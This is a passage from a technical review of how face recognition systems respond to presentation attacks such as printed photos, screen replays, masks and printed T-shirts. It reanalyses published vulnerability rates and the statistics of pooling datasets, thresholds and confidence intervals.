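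The high FNMR explains only part of the effect. ISV accepted 49.9% of genuine samples and 14.8% of attacks, so it must have given attacks lower scores on average. But that difference is useless at any threshold that people would tolerate. Combined measures can hide this problem. Adding IAPMR and FNMR, as RIAPAR does for full systems, gives 65% for ISV and 100% for FaceNet on REPLAY-MOBILE, which makes ISV look much better than FaceNet even though ISV is unusable.

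The researchers also looked at the individual attacks that VGG-Face scored highest and lowest. The most successful ones produced well-cropped, frontal, reasonably lit faces. Some of the least successful produced crooked faces because the software had located the eyes incorrectly, perhaps because of shadows or reflections from glasses. For one woman in MSU-MFSD, VGG-Face rejected both the attack and her genuine sample. Some of the few failed attacks therefore failed because of poor image preparation, which would have made a genuine user harder to recognise too.

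### Printed photos and screens

Separating the attacks by type doesn't reveal a safe category. The figures below are IAPMRs in per cent at the EER threshold.

| Dataset and attack type | VGG-Face | LightCNN | FaceNet | ROC-SDK | ISV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY-ATTACK, printed photo | 98.8 | 96.2 | 100 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK, phone screen | 97.5 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 91.2 |
| REPLAY-ATTACK, tablet screen | 98.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
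| MSU-MFSD, printed photo | 93.3 | 93.3 | 100 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| MSU-MFSD, phone screen | 90.7 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| MSU-MFSD, tablet screen | 93.3 | 93.7 | 100 | 82.0 | 98.3 |
| REPLAY-MOBILE, printed photo | 91.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| REPLAY-MOBILE, monitor | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 96.8 |

The monitor attacks in REPLAY-MOBILE succeeded more often than most of the tablet attacks in the two older datasets. Mohammadi and colleagues link this to the newer, better screen. The screen may well have helped, but REPLAY-MOBILE also has different people and cameras with a much higher resolution than REPLAY-ATTACK's webcam. These differences matter less when comparing attacks within REPLAY-MOBILE. All five recognisers accepted more monitor attacks than printed photos in that dataset, although the difference was small for LightCNN and FaceNet, which accepted nearly all of both.

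### Are more accurate recognisers more vulnerable?

Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that they had verified their hypothesis that more accurate recognisers are more vulnerable. On the merged data at the EER threshold, HTER was 0.3% for FaceNet, 1.2% for both VGG-Face and LightCNN, 4.9% for ROC-SDK and 7.3% for ISV. From most to least vulnerable, the order was FaceNet, LightCNN, VGG-Face, ISV, ROC-SDK. This is similar to the order of accuracy, but ROC-SDK was less vulnerable than ISV despite being more accurate.

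Five systems are a small sample for such a claim. Before rounding, VGG-Face was slightly more accurate than LightCNN, so the two orders differ by swaps in two neighbouring pairs. Of the 120 possible orders of five systems, 8 agree with the accuracy order at least this closely, measured by rank correlation, so chance would produce such agreement about one time in 15. At an FMR of 0.1% the two orders match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

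That exact match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures are arithmetically linked. Attacks get scores similar to those of genuine users, so a recogniser that rejects many genuine users will also reject many attacks. Rejecting genuine users also raises its HTER, so it counts as inaccurate. It is fairer to subtract the share of genuine users accepted from the share of attacks accepted. At the EER threshold, the difference is +1.2 percentage points for LightCNN, +0.4 for FaceNet, −0.9 for ISV, −1.0 for VGG-Face and −7.4 for ROC-SDK. Only ROC-SDK stands out, and ISV, the least accurate system, falls in the middle.

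At an FMR of 0.1%, ISV's difference grows to −18.9 points, which favours the hypothesis. But ISV's threshold at that FMR is in the middle of its genuine scores, so a small drop in score turns many acceptances into rejections. The same drop would cause few rejections for the networks, because their thresholds are far below most of their genuine scores.

ROC-SDK produced no template for some images, possibly because it filters out those of low quality, and this may explain its lower IAPMR. If it does filter them, it rejected some attacks, along with some genuine samples, because the images were poor. The researchers couldn't check this because the company does not publish its method.

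The five systems also differ in too many ways to single out accuracy as the cause. The three most accurate are all neural networks with large training sets, while the other two are a statistical method trained on 37 men and a commercial product whose workings are secret. Any of these differences could affect how a recogniser scores a photo of a photo. The accuracy ranking also changes with the people tested. On MOBIO, with the threshold at an FMR of 0.1%, ROC-SDK and ISV did better than VGG-Face on the 24 people in the development set, but VGG-Face did much better on the 38 people in the evaluation set.

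Older results suggest that moving from earlier methods to neural networks made only a modest difference to vulnerability to this kind of attack. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) lists previous tests on REPLAY-ATTACK in which four methods without neural networks accepted between 88.5% and 95.0% of attacks at the EER threshold. LightCNN also accepted 95.0% on that dataset at an EER threshold. The earlier methods already accepted so many attacks that neural networks could add only a few points.

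The hypothesis is still plausible, since a recogniser has to be accurate enough to match Anna's photo with Anna before the photo can fool it. It is harder to establish whether vulnerability keeps rising with accuracy among recognisers that are all accurate. One could test this by attacking a single network at several stages of its training, keeping the design and the training images the same.

### Newer networks and medical masks

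Researchers have since improved on the networks behind the 2017 results. ArcFace, published in 2019, became a common reference point. During training, it places faces on a sphere and requires an angular gap between different people. This gap makes it harder to confuse Anna with Carl, but it doesn't train the network to distinguish Anna from her photo.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fang, Damer and colleagues (2021) attacked ArcFace, VGG-Face and SphereFace in *Real Masks and Spoof Faces*. They used their own dataset, in which 47 people recorded themselves at home with and without medical masks. Recordings from the first day were used for enrolment and those from the next two days as genuine samples. All attacks were prints or screen replays. Some showed a face wearing a medical mask, and in others a real medical mask was placed over an uncovered face on the paper or screen. The table gives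 acceptance rates in per cent at an FMR of 1%, when enrolled and genuine faces were uncovered.

| Recogniser | Genuine users | Attacks with uncovered face | Attacks showing a masked face | Attacks with a real medical mask on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 100 | 98.4 | 81.6 | 97.1 |
| VGG-Face | 100 | 99.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 |
| SphereFace | 75.9 | 66.3 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

ArcFace was about as vulnerable to ordinary photos and replays as the networks of 2017. Like ISV, SphereFace accepted fewer attacks but also rejected about a quarter of genuine samples. The researchers set the threshold on the same 47 people they used to test the attacks, so they did not check it on new people, as a separate development set would have allowed.

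In another part of the test, Fang and colleagues set the threshold for genuine users who wore medical masks but had enrolled without them. At that threshold, SphereFace accepted only 20.0% of genuine users but 84.2% of attacks with uncovered faces, because the attack photos resembled the enrolled images more than the masked users did. A high FNMR therefore doesn't guarantee a low IAPMR, and a threshold adapted to difficult conditions can help an attacker who avoids those conditions.

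### Printed T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues tested faces printed on T-shirts, which border agencies had already identified as a possible means of attack. Eight people wore 100 different shirts in eight poses, which produced 1,608 attacks. The faces came from an image generator, so the targets don't exist. To imitate several photos of one person, the researchers varied each face's age, expression, viewpoint and lighting. They attacked ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product. They set the thresholds using 282,492 impostor comparisons from FRGCv2, a separate dataset of real people.

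At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 98.9% of attacks and the commercial product 99.6% when the enrolled image was the one printed on the shirt. These rates fell to 92.7% and 96.7% when the enrolled image was a different one of the same synthetic person. Generated images of the same person may be easier to match than photos taken years apart, so even the lower rates could overstate the risk from an attacker without the exact image.

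These percentages also depend on the system choosing the face printed on the shirt. The researchers used face-detection software to crop that face and passed only the crop to the recogniser. The software found the printed face in over 99% of the images, but in most poses it nearly always found the wearer's real face too. A complete system could refuse access or call a member of staff when it detects a second face, so the actual rate of successful attacks might be much lower.

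Ibsen and colleagues take the commercial product's higher IAPMR as further support for the link between accuracy and vulnerability, but a comparison of only two recognisers, one of them a closed product, adds little evidence. A later chapter by Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, repeats the figure of about 99% for a known enrolled image, but it uses the same recordings and is not a new test of recognisers.

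### Silicone masks

*Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, 2018) was the first study to test flexible custom-made masks against recognition networks. It used the CSMAD dataset, whose masks cost about 4,000 US dollars each, according to the dataset's record (Idiap Research Institute, 2018). Fang and colleagues cite the experiments as clear evidence that networks are vulnerable to such masks.

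Two commercial products, VeriLook and FaceVACS, did better. *Custom Silicone Face Masks* (Raghavendra, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2019) tested them on CSMAD-Mobile, a new phone dataset with masks of eight people. Ibsen and colleagues report average attack success rates of 16.8% and 14.3% across three phones at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, with a worst single result of 28.2%. At a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, the products stopped the mask attacks.

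In an earlier test that they also list, VeriLook accepted all the high-quality photo and replay attacks from CASIA-FASD at an FMR of 0.01%. An expensive mask was thus much less effective than a good picture, at least against this product. This is probably because a picture copies the target's appearance directly, while a mask maker has to reconstruct it. Eight masks are too few to determine how much of the result depends on the maker's skill.

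Newer mask datasets don't necessarily help with this question. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) recorded 51,218 attack images with 28 printed nylon masks, but tested liveness detectors and reported no IAPMR.

### Projected faces in 2026

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested an optical attack in which the camera captures a faint image of the target over another face. They attacked VGG-Face, ArcFace and three more recent recognisers: MagFace and AdaFace, which adapt to image quality during training, and buffalo_l, a widely used model from the open InsightFace project. The attacks covered 100 people from one existing photo collection, but for the impostor scores they merged REPLAY-MOBILE, SiW and NUAA, an older set of photo attacks. Among these later tests, only this one used merged data, and only for the thresholds, so the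 later evidence on IAPMR comes from single datasets.

The researchers report IAPAR, the newer name for IAPMR. All figures in the table are percentages of 8,482 video frames, except FNMR, which is given at an FMR of 1%.

| Recogniser | FNMR | IAPAR, FMR 1% | Accepted as the target, FMR 1% | IAPAR, FMR 5% | Accepted as the target, FMR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 14.81 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
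| AdaFace | 0.00 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 8.35 | 8.35 |
| buffalo_l | 0.00 | 7.26 | 7.26 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| VGG-Face | 3.70 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 26.70 | 6.07 |
| ArcFace | 0.00 | 13.67 | 0.00 | 32.75 | 6.73 |

ArcFace has the highest IAPAR at both thresholds, but at an FMR of 1% it matched no frame to the target. Nearly all of its errors were matches with someone who appeared in neither of the two blended images. Such errors are a security problem in a system that searches a gallery, but they are not successful impersonations of a chosen person. IAPMR counts only matches with the target, and by that measure buffalo_l is the most vulnerable of the five networks at both thresholds.

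Even the highest of these rates is far below those for ordinary photos, partly because the sampled frames include every strength of projection, down to none. But an attacker needs only one accepted frame. At an FMR of 1%, buffalo_l accepted 7.26% of frames, yet 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one accepted frame. For ArcFace, 81 videos did when third-person matches were included.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute MagFace's low figures to how it handles image quality. MagFace also had the highest FNMR, so the caution about ISV and SphereFace applies here too. The FNMR values are uncertain, because 14.81% and 3.70% match 4 and 1 rejections out of 27, which suggests that there may have been very few genuine comparisons. Among the most accurate recognisers, accuracy on genuine users was a poor guide to vulnerability. AdaFace, buffalo_l and ArcFace all had an FNMR of zero, but the rates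 at which they accepted attacks as the target ranged from 0% to 7.26% at the same FMR.

The face behind the projection was a photo on a laptop screen, which the researchers used instead of a living person to make the test repeatable. They expect that live subjects would not change their conclusions, but they did not test any.

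## How thresholds, weights and repeated samples change the pooled figure

At an FMR of 0.1%, ISV's IAPMR was 82.0%, 95.0% and 14.8% on three separate datasets, and 36.1% after Mohammadi and colleagues merged them. The recogniser and the attack recordings stayed the same, but merging changed how much each dataset counted and which threshold its attacks had to reach. All these figures are also less precise than the 3,220 attack samples suggest, because many samples are nearly identical.

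### Two changes in one number

Suppose that dataset i supplies nᵢ of the N attacks in a pool, and that the recogniser accepts a share IAPMRᵢ(τ) of them at threshold τ. The pooled figure is the total number of accepted attacks divided by N, which equals a weighted average:

IAPMR of the pool = Σ (nᵢ / N) × IAPMRᵢ(τ)

Σ is the sum over all datasets. This formula applies the same threshold τ to every dataset, whereas each separate result uses its own threshold τᵢ. So the pooled figure can differ from a plain average of the separate results because of the weights, the threshold or both.

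At the separate rates, ISV accepted 328 of the 400 attacks in REPLAY-ATTACK, 855 of 900 in MSU-MFSD and about 284 of 1,920 in REPLAY-MOBILE, for a total of about 1,467 of 3,220, or 45.6%. The pooled IAPMR would have been 45.6% if merging had affected only the weights. The reported IAPMR is 36.1%, which corresponds to about 1,162 accepted attacks, so the common threshold accounts for the difference of 9.5 percentage points.

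The simple mean of the three separate rates is 63.9%. Weighting by samples lowers this by 18.4 points, and then applying the common threshold lowers it by another 9.5. Applying the threshold first would probably split the drop differently, but calculating that split requires each dataset's rate at the common threshold, which the study does not report.

### What counts as one attack

Sample weights depend on how many frames the researchers took from each video. Idiap lists 400 attack videos in REPLAY-ATTACK's test set, and the study used 400 attack samples from it, so each video supplied one sample. MSU-MFSD's evaluation set has 90 attack videos (six for each of 15 people), and REPLAY-MOBILE's has 192 (16 for each of 12 people). These two datasets supplied ten samples per video.

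The table compares ISV's average at an FMR of 0.1% under four ways of counting, with a separate threshold for each dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Unit with equal weight | Weight of REPLAY-ATTACK | Weight of MSU-MFSD | Weight of REPLAY-MOBILE | Average IAPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12.4 | 28.0 | 59.6 | 45.6 |
| Dataset | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 63.9 |
| Attack video | 58.7 | 13.2 | 28.2 | 64.8 |
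| Person | 42.6 | 31.9 | 25.5 | 69.0 |

If the researchers had taken ten frames from every REPLAY-ATTACK video too, the sample-weighted average would have been 64.8% instead of 45.6%, even though no attack would have been easier or harder.

Weighting each person equally suits a question about the average enrolled user, while weighting each dataset equally prevents a large dataset from dominating the pooled figure. Neither reflects how often real attackers use each method or how common each camera is. An operator who knows that nearly all customers use phones could reasonably give REPLAY-MOBILE most of the weight, since its cameras are a phone and a tablet. The weights should depend on how the figure will be used, so a benchmark with no particular use has no obviously correct weights.

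The choice of weights hardly matters for some recognisers. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in it. FaceNet accepted between 99.5% and 100% of the attacks in each dataset at an FMR of 0.1%, so different weights could move its average by at most 0.5 percentage points. ISV's rates span 80.2 percentage points at the same FMR, so different weights could move its average much further.

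### How merging moves the threshold

The same calculation for all five recognisers separates the effect of the common threshold from that of the weights. The last column is the merged IAPMR minus the sample-weighted mean of the separate rates. The other figures are percentages.

| Recogniser | Threshold | Lowest and highest dataset | Weighted mean | Merged | Effect of common threshold, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
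| VGG-Face | EER | 92.4–98.2 | 94.9 | 97.0 | +2.1 |
| VGG-Face | FMR 0.1% | 90.7–99.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 | +0.2 |
| LightCNN | EER | 93.4–99.9 | 97.5 | 99.8 | +2.3 |
| LightCNN | FMR 0.1% | 98.0–99.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| FaceNet | EER | 99.0–99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | +0.3 |
| FaceNet | FMR 0.1% | 99.5–100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| ROC-SDK | EER | 83.3–91.5 | 89.0 | 87.8 | −1.2 |
| ROC-SDK | FMR 0.1% | 77.3–87.5 | 84.6 | 84.5 | −0.1 |
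| ISV | EER | 90.8–92.2 | 91.7 | 94.4 | +2.7 |
| ISV | FMR 0.1% | 14.8–95.0 | 45.6 | 36.1 | −9.5 |

At the EER threshold, ISV's IAPMR is 94.4% on the merged data, higher than on any of the three datasets alone. Weighting can't explain this, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest rate it combines. The common threshold raised ISV's IAPMR here but lowered it at an FMR of 0.1%, so merging can make a recogniser look either safer or less safe.

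A common threshold can alter the results for individual datasets even if the pooled figure seems unremarkable, as happened with LightCNN. At each dataset's own EER threshold, LightCNN rejected about 20 attacks in REPLAY-ATTACK and 59 in MSU-MFSD. At the common threshold, its merged IAPMR of 99.8% means that it rejected at most eight attacks in the entire pool. The common threshold must therefore have been more lenient for these two datasets than their own thresholds.

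Such shifts come from the development sets. Mohammadi and colleagues do not list the number of impostor pairs, the zero-effort comparisons that determine the FMR, but the composition of the datasets gives an approximate figure. MSU-MFSD has ten people in its development set with ten test samples each, so comparing every sample with the nine other people gives 900 pairs. The same calculation gives about 840 pairs for REPLAY-ATTACK (60 samples × 14 people) and 24,000 for REPLAY-MOBILE (1,600 × 15). The published error rates fit this method. For example, it gives 150 genuine comparisons in MSU-MFSD's evaluation set, and FNMRs of 12.7%, 4.0% and 1.3% match 19, 6 and 2 rejections.

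REPLAY-MOBILE supplies about 93% of the impostor pairs that set the common FMR threshold, but only 60% of the attacks on which the study reports IAPMR. The number of pairs grows with both the samples per person and the number of other people, so a dataset that is large in both respects makes up an even larger share of the pairs than of the attacks.

ISV needed a very strict threshold to reach an FMR of 0.1% on REPLAY-MOBILE, and after merging, attacks from the other two datasets had to meet nearly the same threshold. If the common threshold was exactly REPLAY-MOBILE's own, ISV still accepted 284 attacks from that dataset, and the other 878 accepted attacks came from REPLAY-ATTACK and MSU-MFSD. ISV's IAPMR on those two datasets together would then have fallen from 91% to about 68%, while the share of their genuine samples that it rejected would have risen from 5% to about 21%. The stricter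 threshold therefore lowered the pooled IAPMR but also made ISV reject more genuine users, as it had on REPLAY-MOBILE.

The 9.5 points also contain some noise from the small datasets. An FMR of 0.1% allows 24 false matches among REPLAY-MOBILE's 24,000 pairs, but fewer than one among 840 or 900, so the separate thresholds for REPLAY-ATTACK and MSU-MFSD depended on one or two unusually similar pairs of people. ISO/IEC (2006), the general standard for biometric performance testing, includes two rules of thumb for independent comparisons in its annex on test size. Under the "rule of 3", zero errors in n comparisons support a claim that the true error rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even with no false matches, 840 pairs would support only an FMR below 0.36%. The "rule of 30" requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the estimate. The merged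 development set comes close, as it allows about 26 false matches, but its comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same 41 people.

Merging the datasets provides enough pairs to set a threshold at a low FMR with some stability, but that threshold mostly reflects the people and cameras of the largest dataset.

### Impostor pairs from different datasets

A merged benchmark can also include comparisons across datasets, such as a phone recording from REPLAY-MOBILE against a template from REPLAY-ATTACK. *Part 1* of a software guide for earlier experiments on REPLAY-ATTACK describes matching each real sample with its own user's model and with all the other models. On the merged development set, this rule would produce 1,760 × 40 = 70,400 impostor pairs, compared with 25,740 if comparisons stay within each dataset.

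Mohammadi and colleagues describe the merged protocol as consisting of the three datasets' protocols and do not mention comparisons across datasets. This suggests that they made none but doesn't rule them out. A reader with the study's score files could check by counting the impostor scores. The code is public, in Idiap's *bob.paper.deepfacevuln2017* repository.

Two images from different datasets would probably be easy to tell apart, since they differ in camera, room and lighting as well as in the person. If none of the 44,660 extra pairs caused a false match, an FMR of 0.1% would allow 70 false matches instead of 26, all from pairs within a dataset. The FMR for those pairs would be 70/25,740 = 0.27%. The threshold would have to drop to admit the additional matches, so the IAPMR would rise or stay the same. An FMR of 0.1% would be correct for the pool but would understate how often different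 people in the same conditions are falsely matched.

People who appear in more than one dataset under different labels would push the threshold the other way. This could conceivably have happened with REPLAY-ATTACK and REPLAY-MOBILE, since researchers at Idiap worked on both. Each person in REPLAY-MOBILE's development set has about 100 test samples, so a single repeated person would create at least 100 "impostor" pairs that are really genuine. That exceeds the 70 false matches allowed, so the threshold would have to rise into the range of genuine scores. The results show no sign of this. At an FMR of 0.1%, FaceNet rejected only 0.5% of genuine samples in the merged dataset, far fewer than one would expect with such a threshold.

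### Pooled and adjusted ROC curves

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem with diagnostic tests, whose results often depend on a patient's age or on the hospital that performs the test. They describe a test by its ROC curve, which plots the share of sick people who test positive against the share of healthy people who do, at every threshold. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, compare two ways of drawing this curve for a mixed population.

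In face recognition, attacks correspond to sick people, zero-effort impostors to healthy people, and the similarity score to the test result. The dataset is the covariate, a characteristic that may affect the scores. The curve has FMR on the horizontal axis and IAPMR on the vertical axis. A higher curve indicates a better medical test, but here it means that the recogniser accepts more attacks.

The pooled curve ignores the covariate and applies one threshold to everyone. If impostor scores differ between datasets, each dataset then has a different FMR, even though the pool as a whole has the intended one. The covariate-adjusted curve instead gives each dataset its own threshold, chosen so that every dataset has the same FMR, t. Janes and Pepe prove that the adjusted curve is a weighted average of the curves for the separate groups:

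adjusted IAPMR at t = Σ wᵢ × IAPMRᵢ at t

The weight wᵢ is the dataset's share of all attacks. For ISV at t = 0.1%, this is the 45.6% calculated above, while the pooled value is 36.1%. The match with theory is only approximate because ISV's actual FMRs on the three evaluation sets were 0.1%, 0.9% and 0.6%.

The two curves coincide if impostor scores have the same distribution in every dataset, since all the thresholds are then equal. Otherwise either curve can be higher. Janes and Pepe show that the pooled curve is lower when the covariate shifts all scores but is unrelated to the disease and doesn't affect how well the test separates sick people from healthy ones. If the covariate is strongly associated with the disease, the pooled curve can be higher. Their example is PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have more PSA and more cancer, so some of the marker's apparent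 accuracy in a pooled curve comes from age.

An invented example shows how large both effects can be. A recogniser's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In dataset A, impostors score 0 on average and attacks score 3. In dataset B, a different camera adds 2 to every score, so impostors average 2 and attacks average 5. The recogniser separates attacks from impostors equally well in both datasets. The FMR is 1% in every row, and the IAPMRs are percentages.

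| Thresholds and composition | Threshold | IAPMR in A | IAPMR in B | Overall IAPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, any composition | 2.33 in A, 4.33 in B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Common threshold, half of all impostors and attacks from each dataset | 4.05 | 15 | 83 | 49 |
| Common threshold, 90% of impostors from A and 90% of attacks from B | 3.31 | 38 | 95 | 90 |

In the second row, nearly all the false matches occur in B. The threshold needed to limit them is stricter than A requires, and the pooled IAPMR understates the vulnerability of either dataset measured separately at an FMR of 1%. In the third row, most impostors come from A, which has low scores, and most attacks come from B, which has high scores. The threshold is therefore too lenient for B, and the pooled IAPMR overstates the vulnerability.

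Which curve to use depends on how an operator will set the threshold. A phone maker that ships one threshold to all customers needs the result at a common threshold, provided the pool resembles the conditions in which they will use their phones. If every site adjusts the threshold to its own cameras, the adjusted figure is more relevant. Janes and Pepe recommend a separate curve for each group when the covariate changes how well the test discriminates. ISV appears to be such a case, since its IAPMR is 95.0% on one dataset and 14.8% on another at nominally the same FMR. Lee and colleagues likewise advise studies of diagnostic accuracy to account for important interactions between covariates and test performance. The adjusted average is still useful for comparing recognisers in small studies, where separate curves would be too uncertain.

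### How many independent attacks are there?

Mohammadi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for every IAPMR. For VGG-Face on the merged data at the EER threshold, it runs from 96.4% to 97.6%, a margin of 0.6 points around 97.0%. This is what the usual formula for independent samples gives:

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 3,220) = 0.0059

The researchers ran their experiments in Bob, an open machine learning toolbox. Documentation that Gentilhomme added to Bob describes the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses only the numbers of successes and trials. The interval is sound for independent trials, but ten frames of one attack video show the same photo of the same person in front of the same camera. If the recogniser accepts one frame, it will probably accept the other nine.

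Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. Suppose each person has m samples, each with variance v, and any two samples of the same person have correlation r. The sum of a person's samples then has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, whereas for independent samples it would be mv. The ratio between the two is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. The merged evaluation set has 3,220 attack samples from 47 people, or 68.5 per person. The study does not report the within-person correlation r, so any value is an assumption. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 67.5 × 0.1 = 7.75, which leaves about 415 effective samples and widens the margin of error from 0.6 to 1.6 points.

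Even this estimate is optimistic, because people with more samples count for more. Each person has 20 attack samples in REPLAY-ATTACK, 60 in MSU-MFSD and 160 in REPLAY-MOBILE. To allow for this, one can replace m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of samples, which is 115 here. At r = 0.1, that leaves about 260 effective samples and a margin of 2.1 points. The table gives both results for other values of r.

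| Assumed r | Effective samples, equal groups | Margin, points | Effective samples, actual groups | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,220 | 0.6 | 3,220 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 736 | 1.2 | 482 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 415 | 1.6 | 260 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 152 | 2.7 | 92 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 47 | 4.9 | 28 | 6.3 |

Frames of one video are probably more correlated with each other than different videos of one person are, so using a single r is a simplification. But the interval is too narrow whenever r is positive.

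Wider intervals affect some of the study's conclusions more than others. The researchers cite their intervals as evidence that all three networks are more vulnerable than ISV and ROC-SDK. On the merged data at the EER threshold, VGG-Face's published interval does not overlap with ISV's, which runs from 93.6% to 95.2%. With 260 effective samples, VGG-Face's interval becomes 94.9–99.1% and ISV's 91.6–97.2%, so they overlap considerably. This overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally vulnerable. Both recognisers faced the same attacks, so comparing their results attack by attack would be more sensitive. ROC-SDK's interval becomes 83.8–91.8% and remains below VGG-Face's. The finding that the networks accept nearly all attacks also holds, since a few percentage points would not change it.

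### Resampling people and datasets

Researchers who have the individual scores don't need to guess r, because they can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 20 people from REPLAY-ATTACK, 15 from MSU-MFSD and 12 from REPLAY-MOBILE, at random and with replacement. They then calculate the IAPMR from all the attacks on those people, counting each person's attacks as many times as that person was drawn. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Keeping each person's attacks together preserves the correlation between them.

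This procedure treats the threshold as fixed, but the threshold depends on which people were in the development set, and for ISV that could matter a great deal. To include this uncertainty, the researchers would also resample the development set and choose a new threshold each time.

Resampling has known weaknesses when error rates are low. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested six methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated face comparisons with 50 people and five images each. In one example, two algorithms had the same true FMR of 10%, but three of the six methods could have led readers to conclude that one was worse. One of the three ignored the dependence between comparisons, and the other two were resampling methods from the face-recognition literature.

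Intervals are especially hard to estimate for FMR because every impostor comparison involves two people, so comparisons overlap in complicated ways. FNMR is simpler because each genuine comparison involves one person, and IAPMR has the same structure because researchers compare an attack only with the person it imitates. But Fogliato and colleagues found that even for FNMR, all the resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow when the rate was close to zero. An IAPMR close to 100% has the same problem, since the share of rejected attacks is then close to zero.

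At an FMR of 0.1%, FaceNet accepted all 900 attack samples in MSU-MFSD. Every resample therefore also has an IAPMR of 100%, and the resampling interval has no width. The published interval, 99.6–100%, treats the 900 samples as independent. Its lower limit L is the acceptance rate at which 900 acceptances in a row would have a probability of 2.5%, so L⁹⁰⁰ = 0.025. Counting each of the 90 videos as one trial lowers the limit to 96.0%, and counting each of the 15 people as one trial lowers it to 78.2%. The last figure is very cautious because it assumes that further attacks on the same person add no information.

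For low error rates and dependent samples, Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval with a variance adjusted for the dependence. This interval, a standard one for proportions, stays between 0 and 100% and is asymmetric near either end. With 260 effective samples, it gives 94.1–98.5% for VGG-Face's 97.0%. When everyone has the same number of samples, one can estimate the adjusted variance of a rate such as FNMR by dividing the variance of the per-person rates by the number of people.

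An interval based on people shows only how the result might change with other people recorded under the same conditions as these three datasets. To learn how it might change with other cameras and attack materials, researchers would have to resample whole datasets, but three are too few for this to work well. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three datasets with replacement, and one of them consists of REPLAY-MOBILE three times. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. If every dataset keeps its own threshold, ISV's interval at an FMR of 0.1% therefore runs from 14.8% to 95.0%, the lowest and highest of the three results. For FaceNet, it runs from 99.5% to 100%.

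Even a pool of many datasets may not represent real use. In *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield trace their work on uncertainty to questions from 1994, including why biometric systems' performance in the field often differs from laboratory results by orders of magnitude. Resampling laboratory recordings cannot reveal such differences.

### What to report beside a pooled figure

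The most useful addition would be each dataset's IAPMR at the common threshold, because readers could apply their own weights. The rate at each dataset's own threshold should be reported alongside it, so that readers can separate the two effects of merging. FMR and FNMR for each dataset at the common threshold would show whether a low IAPMR comes from a threshold that rejects many genuine users. For ISV, the merged FNMR of 45.0% is a warning sign, but it does not show how the rejections are split among the three datasets.

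Researchers should report the numbers of people, attack videos and frames per video in the same table, since a total such as 3,220 samples indicates little about the amount of independent evidence. They should also state how many impostor pairs they used to set the threshold, how many came from each dataset and whether any pairs combined images from different datasets. For the confidence interval, they should state whether they resampled frames, videos, people or datasets, and whether they kept the threshold fixed.

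Publishing the individual scores would let anyone do most of these calculations. Each attack score would need labels for the dataset, the video and the person, and each impostor score would need the identities of both people. For a pool the size of the 2017 one, the file would have fewer than 100,000 rows per recogniser, even if it included every cross-dataset pair in the development set, and would be small compared with the videos. It would contain no faces, so licences that forbid sharing the recordings may still allow its release.

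## Testing liveness detectors on pooled data

The recognisers in the 2017 tests accepted nearly all photos and screens, so a system built on them depends on its liveness detector to stop attacks. Merging datasets affects liveness detector tests more than recogniser tests. The recognition networks had been trained on other images, and the merged data was used only to set their thresholds and test them. A liveness detector is usually trained on the merged data, so the cameras, screens and rooms in its training recordings also appear in its test recordings.

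### New people, familiar conditions

In a pooled test, every dataset contributes to the merged training, development and evaluation sets. As with a single dataset, the result estimates how well the detector handles new people under familiar conditions, if the researchers split the data by person.

Some operators need that estimate. A bank that installs one model of terminal and trains its detector on recordings from that terminal will see new customers in front of the same camera. But the bank cannot choose the printers and screens that attackers use, so it knows only some of the conditions in advance. The maker of an app for any phone knows even fewer, because it does not control the camera either.

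A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this familiarity by training on all datasets except one and testing on that one. The GRAD-GPAD paper reports both tests for the same two detectors, so the results of the two tests can be compared.

### GRAD-GPAD's pooled results

In *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection*, Costa-Pazo and colleagues tested two detectors that use hand-designed features. The first describes the colour texture of each face with 19,998 numbers, which it gets by comparing pixels with their neighbours and counting the resulting patterns in two colour representations. The second uses 139 measures of image quality. Both detectors average their features over the frames of a video and pass the averages to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups.

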